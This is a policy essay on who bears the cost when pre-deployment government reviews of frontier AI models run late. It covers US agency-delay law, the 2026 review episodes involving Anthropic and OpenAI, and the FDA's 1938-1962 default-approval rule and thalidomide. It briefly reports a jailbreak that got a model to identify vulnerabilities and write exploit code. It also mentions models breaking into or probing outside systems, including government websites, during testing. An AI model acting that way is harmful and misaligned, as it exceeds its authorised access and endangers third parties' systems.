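# Who should bear the cost when AI pre-deployment reviews run late

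## What a late review is and who can be made to pay for it

Governments have begun to examine the most capable AI models before their developers release them. Any law that makes this examination compulsory has to settle what happens when it runs late, and that rule decides who bears the cost of the delay. Suppose a company finishes a model and gives it to a government reviewer on June 1, and the reviewer has 30 days. On July 1, day 31, the testers are still working and have not reached a decision. Customers are waiting and a rival is about to launch. The law might let the company release the model without a finished review, or it might make the company wait, with or without something in return.

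An examination like this is a pre-deployment review, in which a government body, or a reviewer the government recognizes, tests an AI model before release. These reviews cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though each law defines them in its own way. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the testing. Under voluntary agreements with major developers, it checks unreleased models for dangers to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The 30 days in the example match the window in a June 2026 executive order, but that order authorizes no compulsory licensing (Holland & Knight, 2026), so no developer needs the government's permission to release a model on day 31.

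### Whose delay it is

The review clock is the number of days a reviewer has to decide, together with the rules for when the count starts, pauses and ends. Many laws start the clock only when the application is complete, meaning that it contains everything the reviewer needs, so whoever decides that a file is complete controls a good part of the deadline. If the developer in the example forgot to give the testers a tool they needed and supplied it on June 11, a decision on July 5 would be five days late if the clock started at filing, but five days early if it started when the file was complete.

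Those ten days in June are applicant delay, meaning lateness caused by the party seeking approval. Agency delay is lateness caused by the reviewer, for instance by leaving the file on a desk. Some lateness is nobody's fault, as when a pandemic closes the testing lab or a test produces such an odd result that both sides want to run it again. Delays are often hard to classify. If the reviewer is understaffed because the legislature cut its budget, the developer will call that agency delay and the agency will call it nobody's fault.

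US law offers limited help in deciding when a review is late. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires them to finish a matter "within a reasonable time" but does not define delay. Gavoor and Platt (2025) observe in *Agency Delay and the Courts* that the baseline for measuring delay is easy to find when a statute or a court has set a date and very hard to find otherwise. They also note that the US immigration agency sets its own processing targets, so it can shrink its backlog on paper by lengthening a target, without processing any case faster.

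### Who loses while the answer is missing

The developer's loss is the most visible. It loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, and it cannot plan a launch without a firm date. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives argued before the 2026 order that a longer review window would slow product releases. The developer's customers also have to wait for the product. This is an inconvenience for most of them, but it could be more serious for a hospital or for a security team that wants to use the model to find vulnerabilities in its own software.

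The wider public can lose whether or not the developer delays the release. If it does, people go without the model's benefits. If it ships the model on day 31 without a finished review, they bear the risk of any problems the testers would have found on day 40, and most of them will not know it.

Late reviews also hurt agencies and taxpayers. Gavoor and Platt list the consequences for an agency that falls behind: lawsuits that disrupt its budget, a loss of public confidence, and hostile attention from Congress, which sometimes threatens to cut the funding of the understaffed office. Rushing to meet a deadline also wastes and misdirects work. For the economy at large, they cite a Deloitte estimate that backlogs at three leading patent offices reduce global growth by more than $10 billion a year. That figure comes from a consultancy and concerns a different kind of queue, so it is little guide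 to what a month's wait for one AI model would cost, but it suggests that the total cost of delay can be far larger than the reviewers' payroll.

When a review runs late, rivals may gain sales if they have already cleared their own review or operate in a country that has none. This worry has already shaped policy. President Trump withdrew an earlier version of the 2026 order amid concern that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. But delay can also hurt rivals. Wu (2025) quotes a 1980 appeals court decision that counted competitors, along with regulated firms and the public, among those whom delay can deprive of economic opportunities. Sometimes the regulated firm itself welcomes the delay, as companies under investigation usually do.

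### Four answers, and the rule they modify

The simplest rule is affirmative approval, under which a developer may not proceed until the agency approves, however late that is. On day 31 the developer and its customers are still waiting. The public gets its full review, and the agency loses nothing, at least directly. Legislatures that found this too hard on applicants, or too easy on agencies, have tried four main ways of changing it.

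- **Deemed approval** means that an application counts as approved if the agency has not decided by the deadline. The developer releases the model on day 31 and the public takes on the risk of an unfinished review. A narrower relative is the deemed waiver, under which an agency that misses the deadline loses its right to object, while the applicant may still need approval from someone else.
- **Stop-the-clock** rules pause the count, usually while the applicant supplies missing information. They charge applicants for their own slowness and protect the reviewer's working days. Their weak point is that somebody has to decide when to press pause.
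- **Term compensation** adds time to a right, such as a patent, to make up for time lost waiting. The applicant still waits but gets some of the value back later. The bill goes mainly to customers and competitors, who live with the exclusive right for longer.
- **Fee-funded capacity** rests on a user fee, a charge on applicants that pays for the agency's reviewers. The idea is to hire enough people that day 31 seldom arrives without an answer. Applicants pay up front, and they pay whether or not their own review runs late.

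A legislature can combine these. It can also lower the stakes of all of them with staged release, in which the developer gives the model to a small group of users first and to everyone else later. A late review then delays only the wider release.

### A deadline with no penalty attached

Many statutes set a deadline and stop there. What follows legally when an agency misses one is, in most cases, very little.

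The leading case, *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), is about job-training money. A federal statute of the 1970s paid local governments to run training programs and required the Secretary of Labor to rule on suspected misuse of the money within 120 days. Auditors reported problems in Pierce County, Washington, in September and December 1978. The department issued its final rulings in February and April 1981, about two years late, and the county ended up owing $373,000. The county argued that the government could no longer collect because it had missed its deadline, and an appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The justices reasoned that resolving a whole dispute takes longer than filing a complaint and depends partly on things outside the Secretary's control, and that taxpayers should not lose their money because officials were slow. Where "less drastic remedies"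 exist, they held, courts should not assume that Congress wanted a late agency to lose its power to act.

The justices added that a deadline might still bar later action in some cases, but that exception has stayed small. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that since *Brock* it had never read a bare instruction to act by a certain date as ending the government's power to act later. Courts ordinarily do not impose a consequence for lateness if Congress has not specified one.

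A license applicant is worse off than Pierce County was. The county wanted the agency's power to lapse, but a developer that needs permission would gain nothing from a lapse, because nobody could then grant the permission. So unless the legislature writes deemed approval into the statute, an applicant must keep waiting when the agency misses a licensing deadline, just as it would under a rule requiring affirmative approval.

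### Asking a court to hurry the agency

The less drastic remedy the Court had in mind is a lawsuit. Section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. 706(1)) allows a court to compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The developer could sue on day 31, but its chances would depend on where it sued. The federal appeals courts for the Fourth and Tenth Circuits hold that a court must order an agency to act once it has missed a deadline set by Congress. Most of the others treat the missed deadline as one consideration among several.

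That more common approach comes from a dispute over telephone bills. In July 1979 consumer groups asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine whether AT&T had earned more than its permitted return in 1978 and owed its customers a refund. The FCC collected comments by the end of that year and then did nothing further for almost five years. Its officials told a congressman to expect a staff recommendation in the fall of 1981, and later in the summer of 1984, and missed both dates. Judge Harry Edwards (1984), in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, used the case to pull six considerations out of earlier rulings, which lawyers now call the TRAC factors:

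1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable in the statute can give that rule its content.
3. Delay that might pass in economic regulation is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake.
4. The court should consider what speeding up this matter would do to the agency's other priorities.
5. The court should weigh the interests that the delay harms, and how badly it harms them.
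6. The court need not find any bad motive to call a delay unreasonable.

The court did not decide whether five years was too long. The FCC had promised a ruling on the refund question by November 30, 1984, so the judges kept the case open and waited for it.

It is unclear how the third factor would apply to a frontier model. A developer's lost sales look like a matter of economic regulation, but the review exists to protect health and welfare, and a court might well see that as a reason to let the testers finish. The fourth factor is the bigger obstacle, because nearly every agency that runs late has a queue.

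Early in 1990, Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, petitioned the appeals court in Washington to make the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide 23 of its applications. The statute gave the FDA 180 days for each, but the company estimated that the agency was averaging 336, according to Citeline's *Barr's Attempt to Force Faster ANDA Reviews Denied by Appellate Court*. More than a year after the petition, in *In Re Barr Laboratories, Inc*, Judge Stephen Williams (1991) agreed that the FDA was breaking its deadline. The court still refused to order anything, because moving Barr forward would have been unfair to the other firms in line. It held that the remedy had to come from the agency and Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Rejects Plea on Generic Drugs*.

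Where Congress has set no deadline, judges defer even more to the agency's priorities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay*, they step in only when the delay is egregious. An applicant usually cannot know in advance which delays will qualify. Gavoor and Platt cite a study that found courts had condemned a five-month delay and excused a ten-year one. In their own count of 103 published appeals court opinions from 1992 to 2022, the plaintiff usually lost.

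Winning does not bring a quick answer either. The court can order the agency to decide but cannot dictate the decision, and judges often begin by asking the agency to propose a timetable. In 2013 the appeals court in Washington ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume work on the license application for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site, even though everyone agreed that the commission lacked the money to finish. That is about as forceful as this remedy gets, and it only required the commission to continue processing the application.

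An agency can also end the suit by doing what it was late in doing. Tutt, Callahan and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, describe how this happened to their client Baoming Chen, who applied for an immigration waiver in April 2021 and sued after nearly two years without an answer. Fifteen months later the trial judge dismissed the case as premature, partly because a win would only have moved Chen ahead of others in the queue. Chen appealed on a Friday, the agency approved his application the following Monday, and the appeals court then dismissed the case because there was nothing left to order. This is his lawyers' account, and they want the Supreme Court to scrap the TRAC factors. A suit that fails in court may still prompt an agency to act, and Gavoor and Platt's count leaves out cases that ended this way before any appellate ruling. But Chen waited long enough for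 the trial judge's decision to fit in fifteen 30-day reviews, and a remedy that slow is almost useless for a product whose value fades in months.

### Stalling and running out the clock

US law by default leaves most of the cost of a late review with the applicant, and an agency that wants to stall can exploit this. Gavoor and Platt note that officials sometimes use delay for political ends, to slow a program they dislike. Under affirmative approval, a stall works as a refusal, except that the agency gives no reasons and the applicant has no decision to appeal. Officials without ill will also have a reason to delay, because they will have to answer for approving a model that later helps someone build a weapon, but probably not for asking for another month of tests.

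Treating a missed deadline as approval shifts the opportunity to exploit delay from the reviewer to the developer. If approval arrives automatically on day 31, the developer benefits from every day the reviewer loses. Without hiding anything, it can file incomplete paperwork, take a week to answer each question, or submit a substantially changed version of the model on day 27. An agency that expects this may protect itself by refusing the application on day 30, which doesn't help an honest applicant.

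Pausing the clock for missing information stops the developer from gaming the deadline but lets the agency do so again, because a reviewer who is behind can always ask another question. Withdraw-and-resubmit, in which the applicant pulls its application just before the deadline and files it again, also restarts the clock. An applicant might do this to avoid a refusal, or an agency might press for it to escape its own deadline, and the filing dates don't show which happened.

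Fully compensating the developer for every late day would remove its reason to hurry, and if the money came from customers or the general budget, the agency would bear little of the cost. A workable rule needs to charge each side for the days it wasted, which requires a record, kept during the review, of who was waiting for whom.

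## How US reviews of frontier models worked in 2026

In 2026 the US government reviewed frontier models, though no statute required it to. Developers handed over their models by agreement, officials tested them, and the two sides worked out release dates as they went. No rule set a deadline for the officials to answer.

US reviews of frontier models began before 2026. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in early May, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*. By then the White House wanted to go further. On April 7 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the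 general public because of the model's strong hacking skills, and the administration responded with an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

### Ninety days, then thirty

The May draft of that order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with selected outside users, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that reviewed the text Politico published. The broadcaster KRDO reported that some of the AI companies wanted closer to 14 days. President Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before the ceremony. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). PPC Land lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents of the draft and OpenAI as a reported supporter.

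Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a revised version as Executive Order 14409. It shortened the window to 30 days and kept the draft's clause that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for releasing AI models.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore count back from the day the first outside users get the model, which comes before the public launch. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted-partner stage can last. Strictly speaking, a review under this order could not be late, because the 30-day limit only caps how long the government may have the model to itself before that first release, and no official owes the developer a decision on day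 30.

Responsibility was also split among several agencies. The Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments had 60 days to design the process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. NIST has a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI. The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks, whereas the industry worried that it would be too long.

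### Anthropic's 18 days

On Tuesday, June 9, a week after the signing, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the release.

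Despite that work, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

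The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried to reproduce this, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat, and it suggests that Fable 5 gave an attacker little that was new.

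The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. On June 26, day 14, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, day 18, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1.

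This was a recall, so it hurt different people than a late pre-deployment review would. When a launch is delayed, customers keep using the old model. Fable 5's customers had three days to build it into their products before it became unavailable, and Greenberg Traurig warned that software set to use the newest model automatically could break, even at companies with no foreign staff. Anthropic objected more to the process than to government power over releases, and its June 12 statement supported a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases under clear and fair procedures.

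### GPT-5.6 and a 13-day wait

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, next asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed it with Lutnick on June 24, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

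On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month and had expected to stagger the release, but not to need the government's approval for each customer. OpenAI used softer wording, referring to partners whose participation it had "shared with the government".

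CAISI did the remaining tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The government approved the release on Tuesday, July 7, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), published the next day. The public got the model on Thursday, July 9, which was 13 days after the 20 chosen companies did. Eleven of those days passed before the government's approval. Counting from the first previews, the process took about six weeks.

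Whether that was slow depends on what it is compared with. The broad release arrived on time by Altman's standard, since he had told employees he hoped it would come a "couple of weeks" after the limited one. The sequence also resembles the June order's, with about a month of government access, then trusted partners, then everyone. The difference is that OpenAI had planned an open launch for June 26 and learned only at the end of the month how many customers it could have.

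OpenAI put no dollar figure on the delay. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the cost as a loss to other people, since the process kept OpenAI's best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners who need them". This account of who lost out is self-serving but plausible. It leaves out the 20 or so companies that benefited from a 13-day head start on their competitors.

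The same announcement also gave some support for a slow start. In OpenAI's tests, the strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI said that such tests cannot anticipate every misuse, and gave this as one reason for releasing in phases. Some of the 13 days may therefore have been a precaution that OpenAI would have taken anyway.

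It is hard to judge what the public got in return. Altman said on July 9 that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

### A framework nobody outside could read

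The next round of reviews was supposed to follow written rules. The June order gave the departments until August 1 to design a voluntary framework, and on August 3 a White House official said they had finished on time. The official would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself.

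The White House showed companies its framework for evaluating AI models at a meeting on August 4. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing the most important technology in the world by "secret, voluntary rules". Industry's more practical complaint was that firms that had not been at the briefing might never volunteer, because they did not know what they would be volunteering for, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

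The available details of the framework come from people at the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." Reviewers would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who accessed it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, rather than a single office.

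Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense for safety because testers examine the product people will use. But because the model is nearly finished, each day of testing is more likely to delay its release. An early version could go through testing while engineers finished the model. None of the terms Axios reported covers a review that overruns.

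### Request or license

The administration consistently said it was not licensing anything. After Axios reported a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official said the tests and meetings were voluntary.

Lutnick had described the Anthropic case differently. When the controls ended on June 30, he wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Both statements can be literally true, since an export license differs from permission to launch, but the two had the same effect for a company that couldn't tell foreign users from American ones.

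*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that this was licensing in practice. Conner concedes that no single step amounted to a license. He argues that the steps did in combination, because the administration set the standards, chose who got early access and influenced when the public could have the model, all without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI agreed to its limits two weeks after Anthropic lost two products in one evening, and Conner reads the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer that followed.

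The timing is consistent with the action against Anthropic having influenced OpenAI's cooperation, but does not prove it. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before that action, and it had its own reasons to be cautious. The threat could still have mattered without being the only reason OpenAI cooperated. A company deciding in late June whether to launch over the government's objection had just seen how the government could respond, which affects how the word "voluntary" should be understood.

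Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. He wants Congress to grant that power explicitly and temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. He worries that without published rules, an administration could hold back one company's model while a rival with better connections released its own.

In an August 3 letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators gave six senior officials 30 days to explain in writing the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so and the criteria for lifting a restriction. The senators included Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, whose MONITOR Act would write this kind of approval into law. They asked how a company could rebut the government's evidence, how long a decision would take and whether there was any appeal. They also asked about changes that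 officials request informally while a company faces a possible export penalty. Critics suspected that officials had made such requests that summer.

The senators argued that the cost went beyond the two companies, because some customers would turn to Chinese models if they could not predict whether an American one would stay available. They cited the share price of one Chinese lab, which roughly doubled after the Fable 5 suspension. Share prices move for many reasons, so this shows at most that some investors expected Chinese labs to gain.

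### Auditors by December 31

In September, attention shifted from release dates to the companies' conduct. AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites, during testing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. This delay was OpenAI's own decision.

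On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI joined Trump in signing a voluntary safety accord (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to Lau and colleagues. In early October, the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

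The accord had no dates until December 3, when Clayton's task force met the six companies. They agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses the December deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The deadline therefore works much like the statutory deadlines with no stated penalty that courts decline to enforce against agencies, except that it applies to companies. As Faisal describes it, the auditors and an internal team at each company will monitor safety, but neither group has been given a say over when a model is released.

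### Who does the testing

If Congress made reviews compulsory, the burden would probably fall first on CAISI, which did the hands-on testing in both summer cases. CAISI's capacity is the weak point because the June order added no money beyond existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order left unclear what resources the technical work would have. CAISI would therefore have a strong case for attributing any delay to a lack of funding.

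In summer 2026, the government dealt with three developers in about six weeks, and others were not required to take part. CAISI was checking Anthropic's repaired safeguards and testing GPT-5.6 in the same few weeks. Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before July 21.

The timing of applications matters more than the annual total, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the five developers with testing agreements each submitted four models a year, and each review took the full 30 days. That would make 600 days of review a year, or an average of fewer than two models under test at a time. But developers racing one another do not submit at even intervals. If all five submitted a model at once and the staff could test only two at a time, the reviews would take three rounds of 30 days, and the last developer would wait 90 days even though no one had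 done anything wrong.

The companies filled part of the gap. OpenAI sent experts to Washington. Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators, create teams dedicated to the government's priorities and provide a large amount of computing power. This help probably saves time, but it also makes the government's speed depend on how much help the applicant sends, which would make it harder to determine later who caused a delay.

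The number of outside reviewers is growing too. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and Altman promised to match it. Anthropic followed up in October 2026 with *An update on independent evaluators*. The company gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

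OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws to set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

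Embedded assessors could make a government review faster because they already know the company's systems and wouldn't have to spend the first week learning them. They cannot replace the review under present arrangements, because the companies chose them and set the terms of their access, and none of them can answer on the government's behalf.

### If the answer had not come

If July 7 had passed without a call to OpenAI, the company could have launched anyway. The June order did not require a license, and the White House said that week that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. But Commerce had taken Fable 5 off the market with only a letter, and it could have sent another. Anthropic had even less choice during its 18 days, because the export controls were a legal order and ignoring them would have been an offense.

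A lawsuit would have been unlikely to help either company. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government (Section 5(c)). A voluntary review also involves no application for an agency to decide, so a judge would have little to compel. Delays under export controls are even harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that act's section on unreasonable delay. A company could still raise a constitutional claim, but the case would be slow.

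Developers therefore had to bargain. They could send more engineers, change the safeguards, accept a smaller first group of customers, or complain in public and to Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic did most of these things, and had the staff, money and access to cabinet officials to do so quickly. A smaller developer with one model and no one to station in Washington would have had much less to offer, and no deadline after which it could stop negotiating.

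## New drugs from 1938 to 1962: approval by default

From 1938 to 1962, American drug makers could sell a new drug if the FDA let 60 days pass without objecting.

The rule came from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938. The year before, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, and no law had required its maker to test it for safety. The Act required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they did not need explicit government approval.

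### The sixtieth day

In section 505 of the act, U.S. Congress (1938) barred companies from shipping a new drug across state lines until an application for it was "effective". The company had to submit full reports of its safety tests, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods, samples and proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials wrote to the company before then to postpone it. They could postpone it for as long as they needed to study the application, up to 180 days after filing.

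To stop the drug altogether, the FDA had to issue an order refusing it before the effective date, after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. The company could appeal to a federal court. But the FDA could refuse a drug because of inadequate tests or "insufficient information," without showing that it was dangerous.

After the effective date, the burden of proof shifted to the FDA. The agency could still suspend a drug, but only after another hearing, and only if it found that newer evidence showed the drug was unsafe or that the application contained a false statement. If the FDA missed the 60-day deadline, a lack of evidence that had counted against the drug began to count in its favor.

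Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA as a reviewer in 1960, described the daily practice in a memoir the FDA published. About a dozen doctors, several of them half-time, reviewed all the new drug applications. On the 59th day of each application, someone prodded the reviewer to make sure a letter had gone out if there was any concern. The staff worried that somebody would be "asleep at the switch", and Kelsey understood that a drug had once gone through that way.

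The letter usually declared the application incomplete and listed what was missing. When the company sent more material, a new 60 days began. Section 505 does not set out this procedure, which probably rested on the word "filed", since an application without the full reports the act required had arguably not been filed. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a doctor each read the application, and any of them could hold it up, but they had to specify the faults they found.

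Some drugs passed review on the first attempt. In June 1957 the FDA approved Enovid, which later became the first contraceptive pill, within the 60 days, according to *Women's Trials* (2002). Even so, the patron of one of its developers called the review "slow as molasses". But by the end of the 1950s the average review took about seven months, longer than the 180 days the statute allowed for a single filing, so restarts must have been common well before the most famous case.

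### Kevadon

On September 12, 1960, the William S. Merrell Company, a subsidiary of Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative Europeans had been taking since about 1957, under the name Kevadon. Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, had started work on August 1, and this was one of her first applications. Her supervisors gave it to her because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

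All three reviewers found problems with the application. Lee Geismar, the chemist, read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original research. Jiro Oyama, the pharmacologist, asked whether animals tolerated large doses only because their bodies absorbed so little of the drug. Kelsey thought that many of the 30 or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. She wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete on November 10, which was day 59 and the last day on which a letter could keep the drug off the market.

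Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* credits the idea to Barbara Moulton, a former FDA doctor who told her friend Kelsey about an "option three" between approving and refusing. But by Kelsey's own account, such letters were routine, and the agency's chemists taught the doctors how to write them.

Merrell sent new data on December 9, according to KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019). The reviewers found the new data inadequate too, and Merrell submitted again, so the clock restarted at least twice. Kelsey's memoir gives no total, but the true number was probably higher because the argument went on for most of another year.

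Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor. Four of his patients had developed numb, prickling hands and feet after taking thalidomide every night for more than a year. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, had phoned Kelsey repeatedly that February without mentioning the problem. When she asked him about it on February 23, he admitted he had seen the letter. A week earlier he had written urgently to the drug's British distributor. The distributor had put a warning on its label by August 1960, before Merrell applied.

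Nerve damage in adults led Kelsey to ask what months of exposure might do to a fetus. In wartime research, she had found that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine as adult rabbits do. Merrell's only study in pregnant women covered the last weeks of pregnancy, and the company offered to add a warning label instead of doing a better study. In September 1961, Merrell brought its investigators to a conference with the FDA. They criticized the agency until somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and nobody had the data to answer. The review was supposed to end by default in 60 days, but it had lasted a year. Kelsey recalled that Merrell had hoped to have Kevadon on sale by Christmas 1960, the best season for sedatives, and it was now close to missing a second Christmas.

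On November 30, Murray told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application on March 8, 1962, 542 days after filing it.

If the FDA had relied only on the postponement in the statute, its time would have run out on March 11, 1961, more than eight months before the news from Germany. It would then have had to refuse Kevadon formally or let it go on sale. Kelsey could have refused the drug without proving it unsafe, contrary to Scientific American's account. But a refusal meant a hearing, and perhaps a court case, over a pill that seemed safer than the barbiturates it would replace, and an incompleteness letter avoided both.

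### The tablets already in circulation

The review deadline applied to sales but not to testing, because the 1938 act exempted drugs that a company gave to "qualified" investigators, whom hardly anyone supervised. By the time Merrell withdrew its application for thalidomide, it had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors. Some 20,000 patients received them, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant, according to Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

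Many of these doctors were not really running trials. Merrell told them that the drug was about to reach the market and that they did not need to keep careful records. When the FDA asked for a list of investigators, it received 30 or 40 names. It learned of the other thousand or so in April 1962, after Merrell had withdrawn the application, and then sent inspectors to each doctor to collect the remaining supply.

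The agency traced about 17 babies in the United States who were born with deformities. Ten of the mothers had taken tablets that Merrell distributed in the United States, and the others had got the drug overseas. Kelsey thought the count was incomplete because it left out stillbirths, miscarriages and families who kept quiet. Worldwide the figure was more than 10,000, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The default rule caused none of the American cases. The domestic ones came through the testing exemption, while the FDA was keeping the drug out of pharmacies.

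### How much the review caught

Kelsey received a presidential medal in August 1962, and thalidomide has been the standard argument for strict drug review ever since. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, dispute nearly all of that argument. They point out that the FDA never rejected the drug and learned about the birth defects when everyone else did. They also quote two drug researchers who think thalidomide would have passed even under the stricter rules of 1962, because tests on the rodents commonly used at the time would not have revealed the defect.

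These points are mostly right. If Merrell had sent good clinical studies in early 1961, they would have shown a sedative that worked. American babies escaped largely because the application was still under review in November, by which time Europeans had been taking the drug for four years. Delay is an effective safety measure when people elsewhere are already using the product, because the harm can show up there first. But Kelsey also deserves credit, because she had asked for pregnancy data months before anyone in Washington knew the drug caused birth defects, and Merrell had none.

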